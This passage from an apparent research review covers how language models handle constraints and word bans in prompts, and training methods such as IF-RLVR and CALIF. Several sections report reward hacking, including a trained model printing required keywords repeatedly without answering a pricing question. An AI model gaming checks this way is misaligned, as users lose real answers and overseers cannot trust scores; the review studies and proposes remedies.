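The effect of word order may also depend on the length of the list. According to Kutomanov, IFScale found little difference between early and late words in short lists. Models missed late words noticeably more often in lists of 150 to 200 words, but the difference disappeared in the longest lists, where they missed words throughout. For a prompt with a dozen constraints, order is probably a minor concern unless tests on the specific model show otherwise.

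### Planning, retries and self-correction

Vasileva tested three ways of improving complete success without training, each on three models. The first, asking the model to plan before writing, made no difference. With eight constraints, the fitted formulas give 64% of constraints kept both with planning and with an ordinary prompt of the same length. The models wrote plans in most cases, and two of the three always did.

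Retries helped a little. The model wrote five versions, and the prompt counted as solved if any of them met every constraint. The largest gains were 22 to 24 percentage points. For Claude 4.6 Opus, the number of constraints at which it solved half the prompts rose from three to five. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds a third of the time would gain about 53 points, because at least one of five attempts would succeed 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, of the time.

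A success rate of one third is an average over prompts. A model may succeed almost every time on some prompts and almost never on others, so retries help only with those in between. The five versions almost always had different wording but tended to break the same rules.

Self-correction, in which the model checks and revises its own text, also had a small effect. It raised complete success by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. DeepSeek, the weakest model, gained the most, probably because more of its failures were easy to repair.

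Divide and conquer worked far better in Li and colleagues' tests than self-correction did in Vasileva's, most likely because a program gave the model the exact words that were missing. In Vasileva's test, the model had to find its own mistakes, and a model that miscounts once can miscount again when it checks. Missing words are also easier to fix than a wrong word count, because the model can add a sentence containing the missing word without changing the existing text. Vasileva didn't test self-correction with feedback from the checking programs, so it's unclear how much that feedback would help with other kinds of constraint.

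### Results on newer models

Newer models can handle many more constraints when each one applies to a small part of the text. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write documents from an outline, with up to 80 constraints attached to particular sections. For example, one section might have to be in German and another might have to contain a list. A program checked the formal constraints, and a language model judged whether each section had the required content.

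The table shows average scores between 0 and 1. In the documents without sections, every constraint applied to the whole text.

| Model | Constraints tied to sections | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strongest models did much better with constraints tied to sections, although those documents had many more constraints in total. A constraint on one section has to hold for only a short passage, and it appears next to that section's name. Adding constraints elsewhere in the document had little effect on the strong models. Each step up in density lowered GPT-5.5's score for a section by 1.5%, compared with 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano.

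The scores for constraints on the whole text are harder to interpret. GPT-5 nano did as well as GPT-5.5 on these constraints, which would be surprising if the score mainly measured how well a model can follow many rules. Goldstein and colleagues say the number of constraints doesn't explain the closed models' lower scores. Some of the error may also come from the judge, which agreed only moderately with human raters.

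These scores are weighted averages over constraints, so they don't show how many documents were free of mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 on the longest documents with the most constraints. If it satisfied each of 20 constraints with that probability, only about 15% of documents would satisfy all of them. Kutomanov also describes a 2026 study by Eliav in which almost every output from each of five models broke at least one rule once the prompt contained 80 rules, whatever the format of the list. Even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would produce that result, since 0.95⁸⁰ is under 2%.

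*ComplexIF* (2026), a November benchmark that spreads its instructions over several turns of a conversation, does measure complete success. It covers 14 models, including Claude, Gemini and several with public weights. On average, the models solved 33.5% of tasks with one constraint, 21.7% with two and 13.7% with three. The tasks are difficult even with one constraint, but each added constraint multiplied the average success rate by about 0.64, close to the factor of 0.69 in Vasileva's study. All 14 models did worse with each increase in constraints.

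## Why models use words they were told to avoid

A user who bans a word in a prompt normally has to mention it. This can work against the ban, because language models tend to repeat words from their context, as GPT-2 did with "cat" in Wingate and colleagues' experiment. The same tendency helps when a user requires a word, because the mention then reinforces the instruction. The models in Vasileva's tests still avoided forbidden words about 90% of the time, but the risk of failure depends heavily on the word.

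### Semantic pressure

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses a forbidden word more often when that word is the one it would naturally have chosen. Each of the 2,500 test prompts had one obvious one-word answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___". A second language model answered every prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched.

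Each prompt had two versions. One asked for exactly one English word, and the other also banned a particular word, as in "Do not use the word 'beans' anywhere in your answer". Rana sampled 16 answers to every prompt with the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted those that contained the banned word.

The semantic pressure of a word, P₀, is the probability that the model's answer begins with that word when nobody has forbidden it:

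P₀ = Σ p(v | prompt) · p(word ends | prompt, v).

The sum runs over the word's spellings v, which differ in capitalization and in whether a space comes first. The second factor excludes longer words, such as "Parisian" when the word is "Paris". If two spellings of "Paris" have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, and the word ends there 95% of the time, the semantic pressure is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

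Violations rose with semantic pressure.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

The curve that Rana fitted to all 40,000 answers is

violation probability = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀),

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. For a word the model would never have used, P₀ = 0 and the curve gives σ(−2.95), or about 5%. For a word it was certain to use, P₀ = 1 and the curve gives σ(−0.19), or about 45%. Halfway between, it gives 17%.

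The curve describes averages much better than single prompts. Its pseudo-R² is 0.165, on a scale where 0 means semantic pressure doesn't help predict a violation. Two words with the same pressure can therefore have very different violation rates.

The task also makes the ban hard to obey, because "Paris" is the only correct one-word answer to "The capital of France is ___". To obey, the model has to give a wrong or evasive answer. In an essay, it could use a synonym or rephrase the sentence, so the 44% rate is probably much higher than a writer would see with the same ban in ordinary prose.

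### What the ban changes inside the model

Rana also measured P₁, the word's probability with the ban in the prompt. The difference P₀ − P₁ shows how much the ban suppressed the word. The model answered each prompt by always choosing its most likely token, and Rana counted the prompt as a failure if the answer contained the banned word. Of the 2,500 prompts, 624 failed.

Among prompts with a semantic pressure of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes, where the model avoided the word, and 0.19 in failures, where it used the word. A word that started at 0.95 would typically fall to 0.05 in a success and 0.76 in a failure. Part of this gap follows from how failure is defined, since a word has to keep a high probability to appear in the answer. Rana looked at the model's layers to find out where the difference arises.

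Qwen has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and the model's final step turns this list into next-token probabilities. The logit lens applies that final step after an earlier layer to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there.

The forbidden word's probability was close to zero up to layer 21 in every case, then rose in layers 22 to 27. Without the ban, it rose almost identically for the high-pressure prompts where the ban later worked and those where it failed, reaching 0.93 and 0.94 respectively. With the ban, it peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22 when the ban worked, but kept rising to 0.86 when it failed. These figures cover only the word's first token, which can also begin a permitted word, so they don't exactly match the suppression figures.

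Each layer applies attention, which can carry information about the ban to the answer's position, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. At layer 27, with the ban in place, the feed-forward network added 9.7 to the forbidden word's raw score when the model avoided the word and 12.4 when it used it. Attention subtracted 1.2 and 0.8, respectively. The feed-forward difference is larger, and would multiply the word's odds by about 16 if all other scores stayed the same.

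To test causation, Rana took 250 prompts and copied the residual stream from the run without the ban into the run with it, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Up to layer 17, this had almost no effect, because later layers could still get information about the ban from other positions. When the model obeyed the ban, the swap raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 at layer 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. Only the final step follows layer 27, so the increase there must equal the ban's whole effect. The small effect at layer 25 is more informative, because it suggests that the last two layers can suppress most of the word's probability without help from earlier ones.

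In failures, the same swap lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so on average the ban had made the word more likely. However, Rana chose the 250 prompts evenly across the five levels of pressure, so they included an unusually large share of low-pressure failures, where this effect is strongest.

### Whether naming a word primes it

A common explanation for why models use banned words is priming, in which mentioning a word makes the model more likely to use it. Rana tested two versions of this idea and checked cases where the model avoided the banned word as well as cases where it used it.

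The model gave more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern can't explain why bans fail. The first version of Rana's paper didn't compare failures with successes. It also contained errors in several measurements, and Rana reran all the experiments for the corrected version.

The other version concerns probability and has better support. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures (170 prompts) and 13% of successes (about 240 prompts). Of these roughly 410 prompts, 41% failed, compared with 22% of the rest.

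Priming therefore makes failure more likely, but nearly three quarters of failures occurred without it. In 40% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but the word was still the most likely choice. In another 33%, the probability hardly changed.

In low-pressure failures, the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. Rana treats this as evidence of priming, but some of the increase comes from selection, because a word that starts below 0.2 usually has to gain probability to become the model's first choice. The failures themselves are more telling, because they occurred for about 6% of low-pressure prompts, where the model would seldom have used the word if nobody had mentioned it.

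Rana suggests describing what to avoid without naming it, for example by asking the model not to mention any cities, but didn't test such wordings. Even if they prevented every failure that involved priming and caused no new ones, the share of failed prompts would fall only from 25% to 18%. All these results come from one fairly small model giving one-word answers. Results could differ for larger models and longer texts.

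### Bans in a game of Taboo

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a word for others to guess without using the related words printed on a card. A good description would naturally contain those words, so the game tests whether a player can avoid words that the topic strongly suggests when other wordings are possible. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian cards to two open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and asked for clues of up to 30 words.

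They compared a ban in the prompt with three more direct methods. The first masked forbidden words in advance by setting the probability of every token that matched their stems to zero. The second, gentler method let the model write freely, checked each finished word, and went back to replace any that were forbidden. The third used a sparse autoencoder to find the directions in Gemma's activations that correspond to the forbidden words, then pushed the activations away from those directions.

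A clue complied if it did not contain the answer, a forbidden word, or a word with the same stem or dictionary form as a forbidden word. The table shows the share of clues that complied.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens masked in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
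| Forbidden words replaced during writing | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Internal features suppressed | 55.7% | – | – |

The prompt worked well for Gemma, a model even smaller than Rana's, although Gemma would otherwise have often used the forbidden words. This supports the view that many of the failures in Rana's test happened because the model had no good alternative.

Suppressing internal features worked worst. In this condition, the prompt never mentioned the forbidden words, so it couldn't prime the model to use them, but 31.4% of the clues still contained one. Pushing the model away from a concept makes related words less likely without blocking any particular word.

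Reasoning made a large difference for gpt-oss-20b, which can write out a possible clue and check it against the list before answering. However, Candussio and colleagues applied a penalty for repeated tokens only in the reasoning condition, to stop the model from getting stuck in loops. Such penalties commonly cover the prompt too, which would make the forbidden words listed there less likely, so some of the gain may come from the penalty.

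### Inflected forms and leaked answers

The prompt also banned words with the same root as a forbidden word, but Gemma followed this part of the ban less well. Without a ban, 52.1% of its clues contained a forbidden word exactly as printed, and a further 12.3% contained only a related form. With the ban, exact matches fell by 95%, to 2.6% of clues, while clues with only a related form fell by 63%, to 4.6%. Gemma probably used some of the remaining related forms in place of the exact word. A filter that looked only for exact matches would have missed most of the violations that remained under the ban.

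People made the same kind of mistake. When eight volunteers described words aloud without preparation, 97.4% of their clues avoided the exact forbidden words, but only 82.1% also avoided related forms. When they had time to write their clues, 97.5% avoided both, about the same as for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning.

Masking also made the model give away the answer more often. The instructions didn't say that the clue must leave out the target word. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b included the answer in 3.1% of its clues when the prompt banned the forbidden words and in 17.5% when they were masked. This is probably because masking raises the probabilities of the remaining words. Suppose the forbidden words have a combined probability of 0.80 and the answer has 0.05. Removing the forbidden words leaves a total of 0.20, and rescaling raises the answer's probability to 0.25. Adding the target word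 to the mask would keep it out of the clues.

Masking in advance also blocked many harmless words. One card's forbidden phrase was "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation. The program treated "per" and "la", which mean "for" and "the", as separate forbidden words and masked 2,171 tokens that shared a beginning with part of the phrase. The program masked an average of 469 of the model's 262,145 tokens per card. Checking finished words avoids this, because the program steps in only when the model has written a forbidden word.

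### How informative the clues were

A clue can follow every rule and still be useless. For example, one of Gemma's masked clues for semolina described a small drop of liquid, often salty, such as a tear. To measure how informative the clues were, Candussio and colleagues gave them to both models and checked whether the first token of the answer was among the guessing model's ten most likely tokens. The table shows how often this happened for Gemma's clues.

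| Method | Gemma guessing | gpt-oss-20b guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Ban in the prompt | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Tokens masked in advance | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Forbidden words replaced during writing | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Internal features suppressed | 21.1% | 5.7% |

The prompted clues were the least informative for both guessers. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instructed model becomes too cautious and leaves out useful detail, while masking forces it to paraphrase more precisely. Leaked answers can't explain the advantage of masking in advance for Gemma, which leaked the answer in 1.5% of clues with either method. They could explain it for gpt-oss-20b run without reasoning, because masking raised its score from 18.6% to 24.2% with Gemma guessing but also added leaks to more than 14% of its clues.

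The methods ranked similarly when people did the guessing. They found the answer from 24 of the 63 clues written with masking or replacement (38%), 9 of the 29 written with suppressed features (31%) and 15 of the 64 written with prompting (23%). These samples are small, so chance could account for the differences. The gap between clues from models and clues from people was much larger. Volunteers guessed 85% of the words that other people had described in writing and 95% of those described aloud.

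Under the direct methods, the model sometimes avoided the words on the Italian list by switching to another language. This happened in about 6% of the clues written under masking or replacement and 45% of those written with suppressed features. The prompted clues stayed in Italian. A user who needs a readable description may therefore prefer prompting to the direct methods, even though prompted clues occasionally include a forbidden word.

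### Training against unwanted mentions

If a model doesn't follow bans reliably, a developer can train it to do so. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) trained a model to avoid any topic named in its system prompt. For example, a chatbot for British universities might be told not to discuss American ones. They wanted a single model because training a new one for each banned topic would cost too much.

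They generated the training data with other language models:

1. GPT-4 listed about 2,500 pairs of similar things, such as Nike and Adidas. One of each pair became the banned topic and the other the preferred one.
2. A second model wrote conversations in which the chatbot ended up mentioning the banned topic.
3. The same model criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the mention.
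4. A filter removed conversations where the original reply lacked the mention or the new one still contained it.

This produced 162,000 conversations. Castricato and colleagues then used DPO, with the rewritten reply as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. Because the rewrite starts from the original reply, the two differ mainly in whether they mention the banned topic, so training targets the mention itself.

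The test used pairs of topics that didn't appear in the training data, in conversations designed to draw out the banned topic. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned that topic, directly or indirectly. On a sample of replies, it agreed with one human rater 98.5% of the time and with another 94.5% of the time. The table shows the share of replies that mentioned the banned topic.

| Model | No ban | Ban in the prompt |
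|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, telling the OpenHermes models, which are instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, not to discuss a topic had no useful effect. When a user asked about the topic directly, the models often answered and then apologised for not being allowed to discuss it. After training, the same instruction roughly halved mentions of the topic.

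Castricato and colleagues write that naming a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to mention it even when told not to, but their figures give this little support. Mentions rose by three percentage points in the 7B model, stayed the same in the 13B model and fell in the other two. As in most of Rana's failures, the more common problem was that the ban had too little effect.

The training in this experiment taught the models to obey bans in the prompt without changing their general habits, since they mentioned the topics as often as before when the prompt did not ban them. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and conversation changed little. GPT-4 did slightly better with a prompt alone, which suggests that its developers' broader training had already taught it to follow such bans.

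Strengthening the prompt's influence during generation did not work as well as training. Castricato and colleagues tried classifier-free guidance, which, like contrastive conditioning, compares predictions under two contexts and exaggerates the difference. With this method, OpenHermes-7B still mentioned the forbidden topic in 36% of replies. Exaggerating the difference has little effect if a ban hardly changes the model's predictions.

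The method needs a lot of computation up front. Generating the final dataset took about 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and developing the procedure took another 20,000 to 30,000. The results concern topics, so they don't show how well the trained models would avoid an exact word. Castricato and colleagues also didn't test more than one ban at a time.

### Em dashes and goblins

ChatGPT became well known for using em dashes, the long dashes that set off part of a sentence, even after users asked it to stop. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would avoid them if users requested this in their custom instructions, a standing text that applies to all of their chats. It still used them by default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for November 12 list better adherence to custom instructions as a general feature of the new GPT-5.1 models, so the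 improvement probably came from training the models to follow instructions more closely.

ChatGPT did not become completely reliable at avoiding em dashes when told to. heise online's *Sam Altman* quotes OpenAI as saying only that ChatGPT is "better" at leaving them out. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that some users replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT ignoring the instruction, and that an apology OpenAI had ChatGPT write for overusing em dashes contained an em dash.

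Em dashes are hard to ban because they fit in almost any sentence, so even a low rate adds up. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) measured how often models used them after being explicitly told not to. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still wrote 3.86 per 1,000 words, and DeepSeek V3 wrote 1.57. If the dashes fall at random, a 500-word answer would contain none only about 15% of the time for GPT-4.1 and about 46% of the time for DeepSeek V3. Models did use fewer dashes when the instruction mentioned dashes as well as headings, lists and other formatting than when it banned only the formatting.

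A ban in the prompt can also serve as a stopgap until a developer fixes the training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned these creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". The habit then spread to responses without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the models' outputs as training examples.

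OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. This reduces the words' semantic pressure, which makes them easier for a prompt to suppress. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added a ban to the prompt for its coding tool, Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception when a creature is clearly relevant to the user's request. A simple mask on the same words couldn't make that exception, and would have stopped Codex from helping with a game about goblins. OpenAI doesn't report how often GPT-5.5 broke the ban.

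## Training models to obey constraints stated in the prompt

A developer can combine prompting with training by training a model to obey rules stated in the prompt. A user can still change the rule with every request. Castricato and colleagues did this for banned topics, and other researchers have done it for a much wider range of constraints. Most recent work uses verifiable rewards in training, which greatly improve compliance but can lower the quality of the answers.

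### Turning constraints into instructions

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, created training data from ordinary sentences. Their method, InstructCTG, takes a sentence from the web, identifies some constraints it already satisfies and puts them in front of it as an instruction. For example, one sentence says that information went to Simpson's prosecutors, who ignored it. Its instruction requires the words "Simpson", "information", "prosecutor" and either "ignore" or "overlook", and forbids "message", a plausible substitute for "information" that the model might well have written.

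Zhou and colleagues made a million such pairs for each of five kinds of constraint: words, grammar, meaning, style and length. They then fine-tuned T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, using the usual cross-entropy loss. Half of the training prompts also contained five solved examples, which trained the model to learn from examples as well as from instructions.

The supervised loss gives required words no extra weight, but that is probably less of a problem here. The model can predict "prosecutor" more accurately by copying it from the instruction, so lowering the loss also teaches the model to use the instruction.

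InstructCTG met 97.5% of word constraints, compared with 95.1% for a copy of T0 fine-tuned on word constraints alone. NeuroLogic, which controls words during generation, reached 97.9% but took more than four times as long and had a perplexity of 21.8 instead of 12.6.

To compare training with prompting, Zhou and colleagues trained a version of T0 on constraints other than length, then asked it for texts of a given length. The original T0 succeeded 65% of the time, while the trained version succeeded 82% of the time with an instruction alone and 88% with five examples. Training on other constraints therefore seems to have helped more than the examples did. However, they give only one figure for the original T0 and don't say whether its prompt contained examples.

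The examples also helped with other constraints missing from the training data. They raised success on political slant from 79.8% to 83.4%, and on humour and politeness from 83.1% to 87.3%. Models fine-tuned on those constraints did only about one point better.

### What IFEval and IFBench measure

The usual test of this ability is IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of 541 prompts with one to three constraints each. The constraints come from 25 templates covering features such as length, keywords and format, and a short program checks whether the response meets each constraint. By 2025, many models scored above 80%, including some with only two billion parameters.

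*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that most models had overfitted to those 25 templates. It introduces a new benchmark, IFBench, with 58 other constraints and 300 prompts, most of them based on real users' requests. One constraint requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires a keyword at an exact position, such as the fourth word of the second sentence. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

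Memorised templates could explain the gap between the benchmarks, but some of it may come from difficulty, since Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Even a model that had never seen either benchmark would probably include a keyword more reliably than it would keep a fixed ratio of statements to questions.

A better test keeps the template and changes only the numbers. For example, the training prompts set a limit of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts set a limit of 1 to 20. Models trained on different numbers from the test consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test numbers did about as well as the latter, and often better. Some of what a model learns is therefore tied to the numbers it was trained on, and varied training data reduces the problem.

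### Training on checked answers

Pyatkin and colleagues' training method, IF-RLVR, applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to constraints in the prompt:

1. A program takes a request from a public dataset and adds up to six constraints, avoiding combinations that contradict each other.
2. The model writes 16 answers.
3. A program checks every answer against every constraint.
4. The training algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored above the average for that prompt and lowers the probability of the others.

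The constraints come from IFEval's 25 templates and 29 new ones, called IFTrain. One of the new templates forbids a word that appears in the request. The model would often use such a word naturally, so this template trains it on the kind of ban that failed most often in Rana's experiment.

The reward for an answer is

R = Σ vᵢ · mᵢ · wᵢ,

where vᵢ is the program's score for constraint i, and the multiplier mᵢ and weight wᵢ set how much the constraint counts. If a kept constraint scores 1 and all multipliers and weights are 1, an answer that keeps two of three constraints gets a reward of 2. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer deals with the user's request.

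The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Unlike PPO, it needs no additional model to predict rewards, because it compares the answers to the same prompt with one another:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

Training makes an answer more probable if its Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative. If 4 of 16 answers obey a single constraint, those four each get an Aᵢ of 1.73 and the other 12 each get −0.58. The model learns nothing from a prompt if all 16 answers fail, which happens 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶) for a constraint that the model obeys 1% of the time.

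Models can satisfy many constraints at least occasionally. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt. The share of prompts with at least one correct answer was over 20% higher than with a single attempt, so training had correct answers to reinforce.

The table shows results for Tülu 3 8B DPO, an open model that had already been trained with supervised learning and DPO. Training took about a day on eight GPUs.

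| Test | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, overall | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFEval, keywords | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| IFEval, length | 68.6% | 89.3% |
| IFBench, overall | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench, counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| IFBench, format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| IFBench, rules about words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench, rules about sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |

Training removed more than three quarters of the keyword failures. The gain on IFBench was also large, though its constraints overlap slightly with those in IFTrain. The rule about a keyword's exact position appears in both with almost the same wording. Others are similar, such as the palindrome rule, which requires one palindrome in training and ten in the test. Some of the improvement in the words category may come from this overlap.

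### Which training data and methods worked best

Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. One reason may be that answers earn partial credit. When a prompt has several constraints, its answers are more likely to receive different rewards, so the model can learn from the prompt even if no answer satisfies every constraint.

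Skills also transferred unevenly between kinds of constraint. IFEval scores fell the most when Pyatkin and colleagues left out all training constraints on length or on keywords, and barely changed when they left out those on capital letters or on format.

They also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and constraints. For DPO, they collected answers from five other models and paired an answer that met every constraint with an answer that broke at least one.

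| Starting point | Test | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after supervised training | IFEval | 76.9% | 85.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B after supervised training | IFBench | 25.2% | 28.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B after supervised training and DPO | IFEval | 79.7% | 89.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B after supervised training and DPO | IFBench | 29.3% | 30.6% |

GRPO outscored DPO in every comparison, by nine or ten points on IFEval but only one to three on IFBench. The large advantage is therefore limited to constraint types the models had trained on. GRPO may do better on these because the model learns from its own answers, while DPO used answers from other models.

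GRPO also doesn't require finding correct answers in advance. The five models met all the constraints in only 6% to 26% of their answers, and mostly on easy prompts. Of these correct answers, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and only 2% to prompts with five.

A model can also learn to rewrite an existing answer to meet a new constraint. A second version of IFBench tests this with conversations that already contain an answer, which the user asks the model to revise. After IF-RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7% on this version and 45.9% when it had to answer the request and follow the constraint in one step. Training on both kinds of prompt raised these scores to 72.9% and 54.8%. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on rewriting (50.0%) than on answering in one step (55.8%).

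### The cost to the answers

IF-RLVR made the Tülu model's answers worse in other respects. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge and skills, since its accuracy fell only from 68.7% to 66.4% on MMLU and from 84.3% to 83.2% on arithmetic.

Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well the answers addressed the requests with the constraints removed. The original model's answers scored higher, while the trained model followed more of the constraints.

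In an extreme case, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The prompt also required a response of at least 972 words, with six highlighted sections and five particular words. The trained model printed the five required words in bold over and over, without mentioning flowers or prices. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

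If reward training reached its exact optimum, proper answers would remain far more common than lists of keywords, as they were in the original model, but training doesn't reach it. If a proper answer satisfies all the constraints 40% of the time and a repeated keyword list does so 95% of the time, the model can raise its average reward faster by writing more lists than by learning to fit the constraints into proper answers.

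*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo et al., 2026) found the same problem in recent leading models. Those that followed more of IFBench's constraints tended to give worse answers, as rated on average by three judge models. One constraint required exactly five numbers in the response, which left plenty of room for an explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00 out of 10 for quality. Without the constraint, it gave a full explanation and scored 9.33.

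This comparison can't identify the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. Stronger evidence comes from OLMo 3, a family of open models with public versions from before and after training that included verifiable rewards. In all three pairs, the later version obeyed more constraints but gave worse answers. Yoon and colleagues then trained small open models themselves, in five set-ups, and got similar results.

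| Model | IFBench score | Answer quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| After IF-RLVR | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| After CALIF, a modified reward | 34.6% | 4.59 |

IF-RLVR training sometimes made models worse at satisfying even word constraints outside the original test. On the lexical part of ComplexBench, a benchmark with human-written instructions, it lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 57.5% to 49.7% and Qwen3-4B's from 64.1% to 58.8%. A higher score on program-checked keywords therefore doesn't guarantee better control of words in general.

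### Rewarding the answer as well as the rule

One way to protect quality is to add a reward model, trained to predict which answers people would prefer. When an answer kept at least one constraint, Pyatkin and colleagues added 1 to its reward if its quality score was above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. With a single constraint, the total reward is 2 for a good answer that keeps it, 0.5 for a poor answer that keeps it, and 0 for any answer that breaks it.

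This brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6, close to the original 33.5. IFEval was still 86.1%, but IFBench was only 30%, so the model kept about a quarter of the gain on new constraints. Part of the difference may be because training lasted 1,100 steps instead of the usual 2,000 or so.

CALIF, Yoon and colleagues' method, doesn't need an additional model. It starts from Bayes' rule for an answer y, a request x and constraints c:

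p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | x, y) · p(y | x).

The program checks the first factor, whether the answer satisfies the constraints. Ordinary IF-RLVR does not measure the second, how plausible the answer is as a reply to the request alone. CALIF estimates this plausibility with ℓ, the average log probability per token that the original model assigns to the answer when the prompt omits the constraints.

Simply rewarding a high ℓ fails because language models give high probabilities to repetitive text, which is also a flaw of perplexity. CALIF therefore sets a lower and an upper limit for each prompt. Before training, the original model writes one answer with the constraints in the prompt and one without. Their scores, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, usually serve as the lower and upper limits. An answer below the range gets the ordinary reward, an answer within it gets a bonus of 0.1 if it keeps at least one constraint,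 and an answer above it gets no reward.

For example, suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.9, and an answer that meets every constraint has an ordinary reward of 1. Its reward would rise to 1.1 if ℓ were −1.2 and stay at 1 if ℓ were −2.0. If ℓ were −0.3, the reward would fall to 0 because the text would be suspiciously predictable.

CALIF achieved less than half of IF-RLVR's gain on IFBench but kept answer quality at its original level. Some of IF-RLVR's extra gain probably came from answers that users wouldn't want. Among prompts where the original model broke the constraints and the trained model followed them, quality fell by 2.05 points with IF-RLVR and by 0.28 with CALIF. On three other benchmarks, the CALIF models beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the IF-RLVR models did so in 14.

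Other methods check the content directly. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) adds a check of whether the answer fulfils the intent of the request, along with trip wires that detect reward hacking. Goldstein and colleagues released a training set, LIFT-Train, in which most of the reward depends on whether each section of a document has the required content, so a model that follows every formatting rule but writes nothing meaningful gets almost no reward. They found that training on IFTrain barely improved scores on their own benchmark and often led to reward hacking, while training on LIFT-Train was much less likely to do so.

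### Mixing program checks with model judges

Peng and colleagues' method, VerIF, rewards meeting soft constraints as well as hard ones. It uses programs to check length, format and keywords, and a language model, QwQ-32B, to check everything else. An answer gets a hard-constraint score of 1 if it meets all the hard constraints and a soft-constraint score of 1 if it meets all the soft ones. The reward is the average of the two scores.

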